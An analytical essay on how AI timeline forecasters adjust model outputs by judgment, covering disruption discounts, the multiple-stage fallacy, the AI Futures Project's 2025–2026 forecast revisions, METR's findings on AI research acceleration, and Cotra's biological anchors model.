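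For the depression discount, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology, which gives a 10% chance of another over twenty years. They assumed that half of such slumps would delay AGI past the deadline. The length of the delay depends on the measure used. American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their peak until the 1960s, but inventors kept producing important work through the 1930s. One reader of the paper thought a tenth of financial crises would derail AGI, not half, because earlier crises had no visible effect on model sizes or chess-program ratings. That would raise the estimated chance of avoiding such a delay from 95% to 99%.

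All of these risks are estimated over twenty years, and the authors advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten to reduce them substantially. They give war, pandemic and depression a combined 40% chance of derailing AGI. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 10% over four years and 5% over two. A forecaster who expects AC in 2028 and takes 40% off for world events is therefore applying a twenty-year discount to a much shorter forecast. The risk from regulation is harder to scale down this way, because governments are more likely to act as AI becomes more capable. Anyone using the AI Futures Project's recent dates also needs to account for regulation separately, because those dates assume no deliberate slowdown.

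### A delay and a permanent stop

Disruptions that only delay AI have a very different effect on late dates from those that stop it for good. Let F(t) be the model's probability of arrival by date t, and q the chance of a disruption that strikes before arrival. If the disruption costs d years:

P(t) = (1 − q)F(t) + qF(t − d)

If it stops development permanently:

P(t) = (1 − q)F(t)

The invented forecast from the previous section gave, at the start of 2027, a 50% chance of arrival by 2031 and 90% by 2043. If there is also a 30% chance of an immediate disruption, the probability for 2031 falls to 35%, whether the disruption delays arrival by five years or prevents it permanently. The probability for 2043 falls to 88% with the delay and 63% with the permanent stop. A forecaster who cuts the probability for every date by 30% has therefore assumed a permanent stop, perhaps without meaning to.

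Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were mostly describing delays. They thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so even a short setback would push it past the deadline. For 2100, they count a war or depression only if it leaves the world durably unable or unwilling to build the technology, and the combined chance of derailment falls from 62% for 2043 to 28%. Sanders later guessed, "without much thought", that the overall probability of transformative AGI might be much higher by 2053, at 3%, partly because there would be more time to recover from rare setbacks.

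For the same reason, the paper's percentages are hard to transfer to other forecasts. If a model's median is 2031, a war that delayed AI by three years would move the median to 2034. That is still nine years before a 2043 deadline, but three years after a 2031 one. An itemised discount therefore needs both a probability and a length for each disruption. The paper gives the chance that each disruption prevents arrival by 2043 or by 2100, but says only that the delays would last years.

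### The multiple-stage objection

Critics of the paper soon raised an older argument. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against splitting an event into stages, giving each a middling probability and multiplying them to get a tiny one. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six hurdles and giving him a 50% chance of clearing each. After Trump cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the rest, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

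Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People judge the probability of each stage by how things look today, when they should imagine that all the earlier stages have succeeded and ask how surprised they would be by then. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages always lowers the answer.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had singled out, disagreed. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he treated these as ways to misuse the method. Businesses routinely estimate in stages how many visitors will become customers, which works better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the technique all the time.

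Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the objection. They wrote that their steps were generic enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had adjusted each probability for success at the earlier steps. For instance, they would have given chips and power much less than 46% if they had not assumed progress towards AGI. They also cited the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce high numbers when the deadline is later.

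A small example helps to separate the sound part of each position. Suppose that war, a ban on AI training and a depression each have a 20% chance of blocking a milestone. Someone who treats them as independent multiplies 80% by itself three times and finds a 51% chance of escaping all three. But suppose they share a cause, a collapse in relations between the great powers. The collapse has a 25% chance of happening. Each disruption has a 65% chance if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which still makes 20% overall. The chance of escaping all three is now:

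0.25 × 0.35³ + 0.75 × 0.95³ = 65%

Multiplying in stages gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Avoiding war is evidence that relations haven't collapsed, so the chance of avoiding a ban rises from 80% to 88%, and the chance of then avoiding a depression rises to 92%. The product of 80%, 88% and 92% is 65%. The method's arithmetic is fine, as Kaufman maintained, but a forecaster who used three separate base rates would overstate the total risk here by 14 percentage points.

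The disruption items in the 2023 paper show signs of this error. The paper lists economic depression among the ways a pandemic could delay AGI, then takes off another 5% for depression at its full historical rate. It does adjust for a correlation in the opposite direction, which lowers the final figure. It argues, reasonably, that progress towards AGI makes regulation and war more likely.

Overlap between the five disruptions could raise the final forecast from 0.4% to 0.7% at most. This would happen if they always came together, so that the chance of avoiding them all equalled the lowest single figure, 70%, instead of 38%. Treating the technical steps the same way raises their combined probability from 1.1% to 16%. Yudkowsky's objection therefore matters far more for the technical steps, where cheap computation, good algorithms and fast learning plausibly go together.

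In the comments, a reader observed that Taiwan would matter less if the world had massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the authors had perhaps relied too much on where factories stood at the time. The list of disruptions also included only setbacks, so it could only lower the forecast. The reader proposed adding events that could put AGI back on schedule, such as an international race, an investment boom or scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI. The forecast rises to about 14% if each of these has a 5% chance, and to about 3% if each has a 1% chance. Sanders replied that the authors hadn't allocated probability to such scenarios and that doing so was "very reasonable".

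Sanders also disputed the objection that a war would have little time to interfere if all five technical steps happen only just before 2043. He explained that the disruption items apply to a world that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI, so a pandemic in 2025 counts. This reading is coherent, but it weakens the paper's case for raising the risk of war, because AI in 2025 would not yet have been advanced enough to provoke one.

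### Disruption already in the trend

A forecaster can get every base rate right and still discount too much, because a measured trend already reflects past obstacles. METR's record of time horizons starts in 2019, so it covers a pandemic, a global chip shortage, the war in Ukraine and American controls on chip exports to China.

Suppose that disruptions took up six months of the six years covered by the data, or one month per year. A forecaster who extends the trend for four more years has already allowed for four months of disruption. If disruptions continue at that rate, no further discount is needed. If they double to two months per year, the same progress takes 4.4 years, and the forecaster should add about five months.

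The years since 2019 contain no war between great powers, no depression and no ban on training large models, so the trend includes no allowance for them. Rare, severe events like these need their own item, with a base rate from a much longer period. The trend already reflects ordinary shortages, export rules and moderate pandemics, so they need their own item only if the forecaster has a reason to expect more of them.

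Allyn-Feuer and Sanders probably double-counted disruption a little. They based their hardware forecast on long-run trends in chip efficiency, which had continued through several recessions and one pandemic, and then applied separate discounts for depressions and pandemics. The overlap is small because they were mostly concerned with events worse than anything in the data. It would be larger for someone who fitted a trend to 2019–2026 and then allowed a few months for "supply chain problems".

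### Bottlenecks after the technology works

One can argue for much larger non-technical discounts without assuming any disasters. Kapoor and colleagues, who announced a research organisation called STABL in November 2026, argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to check safety.

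History offers some support for expecting slow adoption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how factory owners first used electric motors to replace steam engines, and only later redesigned their factories to take full advantage of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same broad class as electricity and the internet. On this view, adoption is normally slow, even without a war or a recession. A forecaster would naturally represent this by slowing the whole forecast, but would treat a war as a separate scenario with its own probability.

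Kapoor and colleagues do not estimate the size of the slowdown. A forecaster would have to estimate it case by case, from the usual length of drug trials or the time earlier technologies took to spread through an industry. Their argument is also much more about AI's effects than its abilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly, so it gives little reason to move AC from 2028 to 2032.

They also have a different kind of evidence, which bears on capability. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That could justify a later date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but this would be a technical adjustment, and better results from newer agents would remove it. They do not treat the social bottlenecks as fixed either. They want to know what prevents drug testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently,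 and any success there would shrink the discount for medicine.

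## The AI Futures Project's published adjustments, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has published the fullest record of judgmental adjustments to AI timeline models. Its updates between April 2025 and November 2026 give the models' outputs alongside the personal forecasts of Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and, from August 2026, Brendan Halstead. Readers can work out how large most of the adjustments were, whether the stated reason explains the size, and whether a forecaster treated similar problems alike from one update to the next. They can't tell from the record whether the adjusted dates were more accurate than the models' dates, because none of the milestones had arrived by the November update.

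| Date | Forecast | Model output | After adjustment | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, SC median | August 2027 and December 2028 | 2030 | Model may be confused or missing factors; other methods gave later dates |
| December 2025 | Lifland, AC median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes; data bottlenecks |
| December 2025 | Lifland, AC 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 | No separate reason |
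| December 2025 | Lifland, TED-AI median | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | Model omits automation of chip production and the wider economy |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, AC median | Late 2029 | Late 2029, with wider tails | Caution, offset by intuition and private information |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, AC median | Combined median of three methods | One month earlier | Pace of real progress compared with *AI 2027* |
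| August 2026 | Halstead, AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Output felt too confident |

The mid-2036 figure follows from Lifland's statement that his own TED-AI median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

### April 2025: one forecast, two models

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Lifland's reasons for choosing 2030 when his two models gave 2027 and 2028. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on a confusion, used a poor framework or left out important factors. He also considered other models and rules of thumb, which on the whole pointed to later dates. He didn't attach a number to any of these reasons.

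If 2030 means the middle of that year, the adjustment was about a year and a half from the "benchmarks and gaps" median and nearly three years from the time-horizon median. When Lifland looked back on it in December 2025, he mentioned only the smaller difference.

A forecast that seems to discount a model's output can also be a partial update toward it. In mid-2024, Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence, by which the group roughly means TED-AI, was 2035. Early versions of the timelines model then gave earlier dates than he had expected, and AI systems scored better than he had guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. He moved his median to 2032 by December 2024 and to 2031 by April 2025. His forecast was still later than the model's, but he had moved it four years in the model's direction. The benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded Kokotajlo to move his median later,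 from 2027, where it had been since late 2022, to 2028. Both men gave some weight to the model and the rest to their earlier views, but only Lifland appeared to be discounting the model's output.

The corrections of May 2025 moved Lifland's two model medians later by 18 and 15 months. If his April allowance for mistakes covered undiscovered errors, finding some of them should have reduced it, and his own forecast should have moved less than the model's. Instead, in July he moved his TED-AI median two years later, from 2031 to 2033. The comparison is loose, because the milestones differ and because Lifland also cited "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. There is also a good argument for keeping the whole allowance, since a model with one serious bug probably has others, but Lifland didn't say whether he relied on it.

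### December 2025: coding later, superintelligence sooner

The new model that the group published in December gave much later dates than the old one. With every input at Lifland's middle value, SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down roughly as follows:

- Two years came from a smaller boost from AI-assisted research before SC. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and it had also overstated how much intermediate AI systems would help, partly because of a bug.
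- One year came from treating computing power for experiments, and not only labour, as something that research requires.
- One year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend.

This breakdown is the nearest thing to a base rate for the group's modelling mistakes. The first two items are faults or omissions in the April model, and together they account for three years. Lifland could have started from that figure when setting his next allowance for unknown mistakes, and perhaps reduced it because he had tested the new model more. He did say he was reducing the allowance for that reason, but he didn't give the starting figure.

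The published dates allow a rough comparison of the April and December adjustments. In April 2025, the later of his two models implied a wait of about 3.7 years for SC, and he lengthened it by 40%, to 5.2 years. In December, the new model implied a wait of just under 5 years for AC, and he lengthened it by about a third, to 6.5 years. In percentage terms, the December adjustment was only a little smaller than the April adjustment to the later model, but much smaller than the one to the time-horizon model, which had more than doubled the wait. The December adjustment also had to cover data bottlenecks, so the part for unknown mistakes must have been smaller than a third.

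Lifland wrote that he was glad to have lengthened his forecast in April, because 2030 now looked "more right" than December 2028. He was judging his old forecast against a newer model he had helped build, not against an actual arrival date. By November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, which makes the unadjusted dates look better again.

Lifland stretched the late end of the distribution even more, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This made the wait until that date about 60% longer, so he wasn't simply slowing the whole forecast by a constant factor. He gave no reason for the new figure, but a possible reason appears in a footnote to the same update, which says that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's time-horizon record begins in 2019, so this rule of thumb would support extrapolating it into the early 2030s. The group's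 simulations continue into the 2050s and beyond, and it acknowledged that reality becomes more likely to diverge from the model the further out they go. Lifland's adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027.

His adjustments to "takeoff", the period after full coding automation, were in the opposite direction. He used artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the milestone for these, which the group defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

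| Time from AC to ASI | Model output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| Over three years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland made this adjustment mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Building factories takes longer than writing software, so this automation should matter little in the first few months of takeoff and much more after a year. He therefore made the largest increase in the one-to-three-year range. He also argued that AI companies with plenty of automated labour could shift towards research that needs fewer chips. He thought unknown mistakes would tend to make takeoff slower, just as they would make AC later, but that these other considerations outweighed this effect.

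Lifland's adjusted medians for AC and TED-AI were two and a half years apart, compared with more than five in the model. His discount for AC therefore doesn't reflect a general preference for later dates. A supplement to the update lists every adjustment he considered, which makes it easier to check whether he looked for reasons to move the dates in both directions.

### Kokotajlo's caution

Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't immediately know whether to be more or less bullish than the model. His intuition was that AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI coding had come in the previous year. He had learned to trust such intuitions, and cited a scenario he wrote in 2021 largely from intuition. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong where it clashed with the model, and he mostly deferred to the model.

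He kept the model's median, late 2029, and widened the distribution in both directions. He put about 9% on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on no artificial general intelligence by 2050. Some of his doubts could support later dates, especially those about whether AI can learn continually on the job or learn from small amounts of data. Others concerned the evidence, and doubts of that kind are a reason to widen the range more than to move the median later. For example, METR had used more skilled people to time its longer tasks than its shorter ones, and its curve-fitting method could sometimes lower a system's time horizon after the system improved.

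He also leaned toward somewhat longer timelines because he felt that he should "err on the side of caution". This is a weak reason to change a probability. A cautious safety planner would prepare for early arrival, whereas somebody worried about raising a false alarm would announce a later date, and neither motive is evidence about when AC will arrive. Both are better reasons for choosing a policy or a way of presenting the forecast. The caution may not have affected his median, since other considerations favored shorter timelines.

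One of those was private information that pointed to shorter timelines. He planned to revisit the forecast within a few months and expected to shorten it then. But a forecaster shouldn't expect to raise a probability on average, since any expected increase belongs in the forecast already. Suppose he was 80% confident that he would add five percentage points to the chance of AC by 2029. To be consistent, he would have to expect a fall of 20 points in the other 20% of cases. He may have had something like this in mind, or he may have been holding back part of what he knew. Outsiders can't check which, because the information was private.

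Kokotajlo was more open about what else would change his mind. His timelines would shorten if benchmark trends held or sped up, or if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. They would lengthen if revenue grew twofold or less. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported faster progress in coding than it had expected, and he moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The change came from new measurements and revised model inputs, not from a new adjustment to the output, and it was in the direction Kokotajlo had said such evidence would move him.

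### August 2026: repeated reasons and a new forecaster

In August, Lifland and colleagues combined three ways of estimating AC. Lifland again pushed the result later and gave the same two main reasons as in December, in almost the same words. The paragraph on data bottlenecks was identical. It was consistent to keep that reason, because the model still assumed that data would keep pace with algorithms. But he didn't say whether anything in the intervening eight months had made a data shortage more or less likely. He also didn't divide his adjustment between data and unknown mistakes, so readers can't tell how much it should shrink if the group adds data to the model.

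Kokotajlo adjusted in the other direction, by one month. He based this on a comparison of real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, since progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would give AC in mid-2027. In December he had widened the model's range, but now he was slightly more confident because the three methods agreed.

The one-month change implies that he gave the scenario comparison little weight. His April median was mid-2028, and the group described its August forecasts as only slightly earlier, so the model's date was probably six months to a year later than mid-2027. A one-month move would then mean a weight of roughly a tenth. Such a low weight seems reasonable because dividing by a constant pace is crude. Lifland and Kokotajlo had noted in February that they expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. The pace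 figure also included a survey measure of public attention to AI. One of the authors later accepted, in reply to a reader, that they perhaps should have left this out because public attention doesn't make AI more capable. Removing it would have given an earlier date.

August was Halstead's first set of forecasts. Besides lowering the chances of AC by 2030 and 2035, Halstead changed the time from AC to TED-AI with two explicit rules:

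- **A maximum.** Each simulated takeoff gets a limit of two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. This stands in for automated chip production.
- **A minimum.** A quarter of the simulated takeoffs must last at least six months. This stands in for steps that have to happen one after another and that the model may have missed.

The rule cuts a seven-year takeoff in the original simulation to two years in a quarter of cases and to five years in another quarter, and leaves it unchanged in the rest. It therefore halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years, so a 40% chance in the model would become 20%. Halstead thought that accounting for chip production would make such long takeoffs "quite unlikely". Whether halving the chance is enough to do that depends on the model's original figure.

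The group had already made the kind of mistake that the minimum is meant to allow for. Until August, AI companies in its model could benefit from better algorithms without spending time training new systems with them. Fixing this made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead cited it as an example of the kind of step the model might still be missing. One omission isn't enough evidence to set the probability at 25% or the delay at six months.

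Halstead then had to combine the new takeoff lengths with a later AC forecast. In the group's simulations, early AC tends to go with fast takeoff. Halstead reweighted the simulations instead of delaying every AC date, because a delay would have left takeoff lengths unchanged. Roughly, the 70% of simulations with AC by January 2030 had to count for 60%, so each received a weight of 0.86. The 10% with AC after January 2035 had to count for 20%, so each received a weight of 2. This makes TED-AI later because the simulations that gain weight have later AC and, on average, slower takeoffs. In December, Kokotajlo had questioned the link between late AC and slow takeoff. He suspected that a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

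The adjustments were small compared with the disagreement between the two longest-serving forecasters. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's TED-AI median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, although both used the same model. When a reader remarked in August that their forecasts weren't converging, Lifland replied that the absolute gap had stayed about the same and called this "somewhat concerning". Kokotajlo said it was causing him increasing angst. The adjustments were a year and a half or less, so they can't account for most of the four-year gap, and the forecasters' different inputs matter more.

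### A change in what the forecasts mean

The August update also changed the question being forecast, which now assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The supplementary materials had previously implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, although the authors hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed there would be none. They considered the new assumption more informative than estimating the likelihood of various levels of slowdown, and edited the supplementary materials to match.

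This makes forecasts from before and after August harder to compare. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nothing interferes, and a 15% chance that laws or wars will delay it past that date. The forecast for the real world is 0.50 × 0.85 = 42.5%. Under the new definition it becomes 50%. A chart would show a move towards shorter timelines, although the forecaster had learned nothing new. The August update's charts of how the authors' views have changed since 2021 cover both definitions without a break.

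The change in definition probably affects Lifland's December 2025 adjustments least. He named unknown errors and data bottlenecks as his main reasons for moving AC later, and both still count under the new definition. His April 2025 discount is harder to interpret. According to the published method, the all-things-considered forecasts allowed for geopolitics and the economy, but in his later account he mentions only problems with the model and evidence from other methods. The published documents don't show whether he included non-technical disruption. If he did, his discount for model error was smaller than the gap between 2030 and the models' dates. Otherwise, the whole gap was a judgment about the technology. Halstead's record doesn't have this problem because it begins under the new definition.

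The change also affects how anyone can score the forecasts. If governments restrict AI training in 2027 and AC arrives in 2032, a forecast of the actual arrival date would have been wrong, while the August forecasts would not apply. Conditional forecasts are still useful to a government deciding whether to intervene.

By November the wording had changed slightly again, and the authors assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which rules out a pause or a restrictive law but not an accidental interruption. The August forecasts would seem to exclude a war that cut off chip supplies, but such a war could count against the November ones.

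### November 2026: faster progress than the model had allowed

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

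These figures are the basis for the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same answer:

2^0.8 = 1.74

This is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which doesn't automatically increase when staff become more productive. The result put this form of acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, a closely related measure, the speed-up of AI software research, was among the measures furthest behind the scenario's pace.

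The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Applying the same 80% to 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. Readers also can't examine much of the basis for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

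The model had assigned this speed-up a probability of less than 4%. The AI Futures Project filtered the model's simulations to match METR's estimate, instead of adding another allowance for error, and compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
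| Extrapolation of the research speed-up gained per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In its median case, AI research taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. It also includes the further acceleration from automating more research, which most of the simpler methods leave out. Those methods may therefore give dates that are too late, although self-reported productivity gains could make them too early.

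Several of the five methods depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, so the agreement among their dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. An error in one estimate could affect several rows. It would also matter if Anthropic's recent progress was unusual. The authors wrote the update quickly because they considered it urgent. They thought modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

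Each author's median forecast for SAR was now in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, though Lifland's median for it had been 2035 as recently as January. This set of measurements, along with the other evidence they considered, moved the group's forecasts further in three months than any published adjustment to a model's output had.

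The authors checked both the model's inputs and its structure for the fault. One leading possibility involved coding by AI systems close to the AC level. Another clue is that, if METR's figures are right, each unit of improvement in general capability has recently produced a larger gain in research speed than before. The two may be connected if automation becomes much more useful once few coding tasks still need a person.

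### Arguments over the November update

Some readers thought the group had moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He also argued that many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal progress. If so, some of the November change corrected for evidence that forecasters had previously underweighted.

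A more specific objection concerns the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepted that training compute wasn't a large part of the explanation but considered a likely driver to be compute for experiments, which companies use to test ideas before they train a full-sized model. If AI accounted for half of a twofold acceleration instead of 80%, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.4 times, not 1.7. The filter would then keep a different set of simulations and presumably give a later date. This objection is easier to test than a general allowance for error, since a company could compare its experiment budget with its rate of progress.

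Tadepalli's other objection applies to the step after SAR. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is not evidence that an AI able to do that research will soon master every other field. Companies might still need to collect data from those fields, which could take time however good the AI is at research. Tadepalli found this bottleneck plausible but hadn't studied it enough to take a firm position. A forecaster who agreed with the argument could accept a 2027 date for SAR and still forecast a much later date for TED-AI.

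Davidson (2026) made a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, updating strongly towards the early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A speed-up of about two times without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view that such shortages would hold research back from the start. Shortages could still hold it back later, when AI supplies far more labour and companies can't expand their computing power as quickly.

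These objections would move TED-AI later, whereas Lifland and Halstead had both shortened long takeoffs because the model left out automated chip production. Automated production would relieve the shortage Davidson describes if factories could expand fast enough, but more chips would help less with missing data from medicine or law. A forecaster who shortens takeoff to account for chip production therefore still needs a separate estimate of the effect of missing data.

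## How other modellers have separated the model from their own view

The AI Futures Project publishes a model's date and a forecaster's date side by side, which other modellers have rarely done. Ajeya Cotra put her main doubts into the model as weights. Tom Davidson replaced some judgments with equations. Epoch AI has published a model's output with a warning that it isn't the authors' full view.

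### The weights in biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when an AI project would be able to afford the computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution. She did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded research on AI risk. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP.

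| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to adulthood, scaled up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Network of roughly brain size, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Network of roughly brain size, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
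| Network of roughly brain size, feedback after months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| All animal brains over evolutionary history | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by hand. She wrote that they depended on intuitions that "may differ from person to person", and in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan she called them the most subjective part of the exercise. She did give reasons for them. For example, she gave the first anchor only 5% because AI systems need many more examples than people do to learn a task.

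The bottom row is a haircut in the form of a mixture. The chance that the model is wrong, m, is 10%. The forecast that applies in that case, G, is zero until 2100, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low. Readers can recalculate Cotra's forecast with their own values of m and G, but Halstead's cut of August 2026 came with neither number. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's model gave 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Dividing by 0.9 removes the haircut and gives 52% and 87%. Cotra thought someone could defend an m of 25%, which would lower the figures to 39% and 65%. The choice of G matters less when m is 10%, since even a G of 100% by 2100 would raise the 78% only to 88%.

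Her main argument for a small m was that AI had already matched some products of evolution with very little computation. She estimated that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than our ancestors' brains collectively performed in one second. This is a good reason to doubt that AI needs more computation than evolution did, but it doesn't determine whether m should be 5% or 15%.

Cotra also lowered the probability that a small training run would be enough to produce a transformative system. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have trained one already. She ruled out anything below that level and applied a penalty above it that faded to zero by 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the first anchor's probability and 10% of the second's. Because the penalty is based on an observation, anyone can extend it after each larger training run that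 fails to transform the economy.

She treated the evolution anchor more loosely. She thought she might have underestimated how much computation evolution used, but also that engineers could improve on evolution's methods. She left the anchor where it was instead of estimating either effect, and admitted that this felt like "an easy fudge".

### From affordable computation to arrival

Cotra's model calculates when the computation needed to train a transformative AI system becomes affordable, assuming that prices, spending and algorithms follow their usual trends. She told Filan that transformative AI could arrive sooner if several specialised systems changed the economy before anyone could train a single system able to do so, or later if the training data or practice environments weren't ready. She used the cost of one large training run as a stand-in between these possibilities.

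Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, quoted Cotra's explanation at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She explained that the calculation alone should give dates that are too late, because it covers only one of many possible routes to transformative AI. Other distortions made the dates too early, so she treated the result as a "rough central estimate". She acknowledged that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

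The 47% for 2050 is therefore a calculated probability that the computation will be affordable, given weights that Cotra chose. Treating it as the probability of arrival also requires judging that the effects the model leaves out roughly cancel. An adjustment of zero needs as much support as any other, and Cotra gave no estimates of the size of those effects.

Her other remarks suggest they don't cancel at every date. She expected the model to overstate the probability of arrival by 2025 and to understate it by 2075. Correcting both would narrow the distribution. Yet she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model might be wrong. Perhaps she thought general model error outweighed the two specific effects, but readers can't tell without an adjusted curve.

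Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about ten years earlier than it had been two years before. Epoch AI mentions two of her reasons, which are that she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and became more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough to reach it. Lowering the bar partly changes the question, much as the AI Futures Project did in August 2026, so some of the ten-year shift may not reflect a new view of the technology.

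Epoch AI classed this as a judgment-based forecast, although Cotra was still reasoning with the same model. Readers noticed an odd drop in the annual probability after 2040. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, her forecast implies a 23% chance that it arrives in the next four years, or about 6% a year. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, the chance is 20% over the next ten years, or about 2% a year. A sudden drop could make sense if spending on computation levelled off around then, but one reader doubted that anyone could predict the timing so precisely.

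### Replacing an adjustment with a mechanism

Because Cotra's model takes trends in spending and research as given, a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development has to move the date earlier by hand. Davidson's compute-centric framework, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates that speed-up. It keeps Cotra's starting point, the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 methods, and treats better software as reducing that amount. In Davidson's model, investment and research then speed up as AI takes over more tasks.

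A mechanism like this can change the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that simple extrapolations may give wider distributions than models like Davidson's, and tend to overstate the probability of very late arrival.

In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson still made some adjustments by hand to r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Small changes to r can matter a great deal. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort grows in step with software efficiency. Progress then accelerates if r is 1.2, with each doubling taking about 11% less time than the one before, but slows down if r is 0.8, with each taking about 19% longer.

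The AI Futures Project has stated that its own model builds in most of the factors behind those hand adjustments. To see what building in a factor involves, take a shortage of chips for experiments. Suppose that labour and computing power both start at 1 and combine like this:

research effort = 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power)

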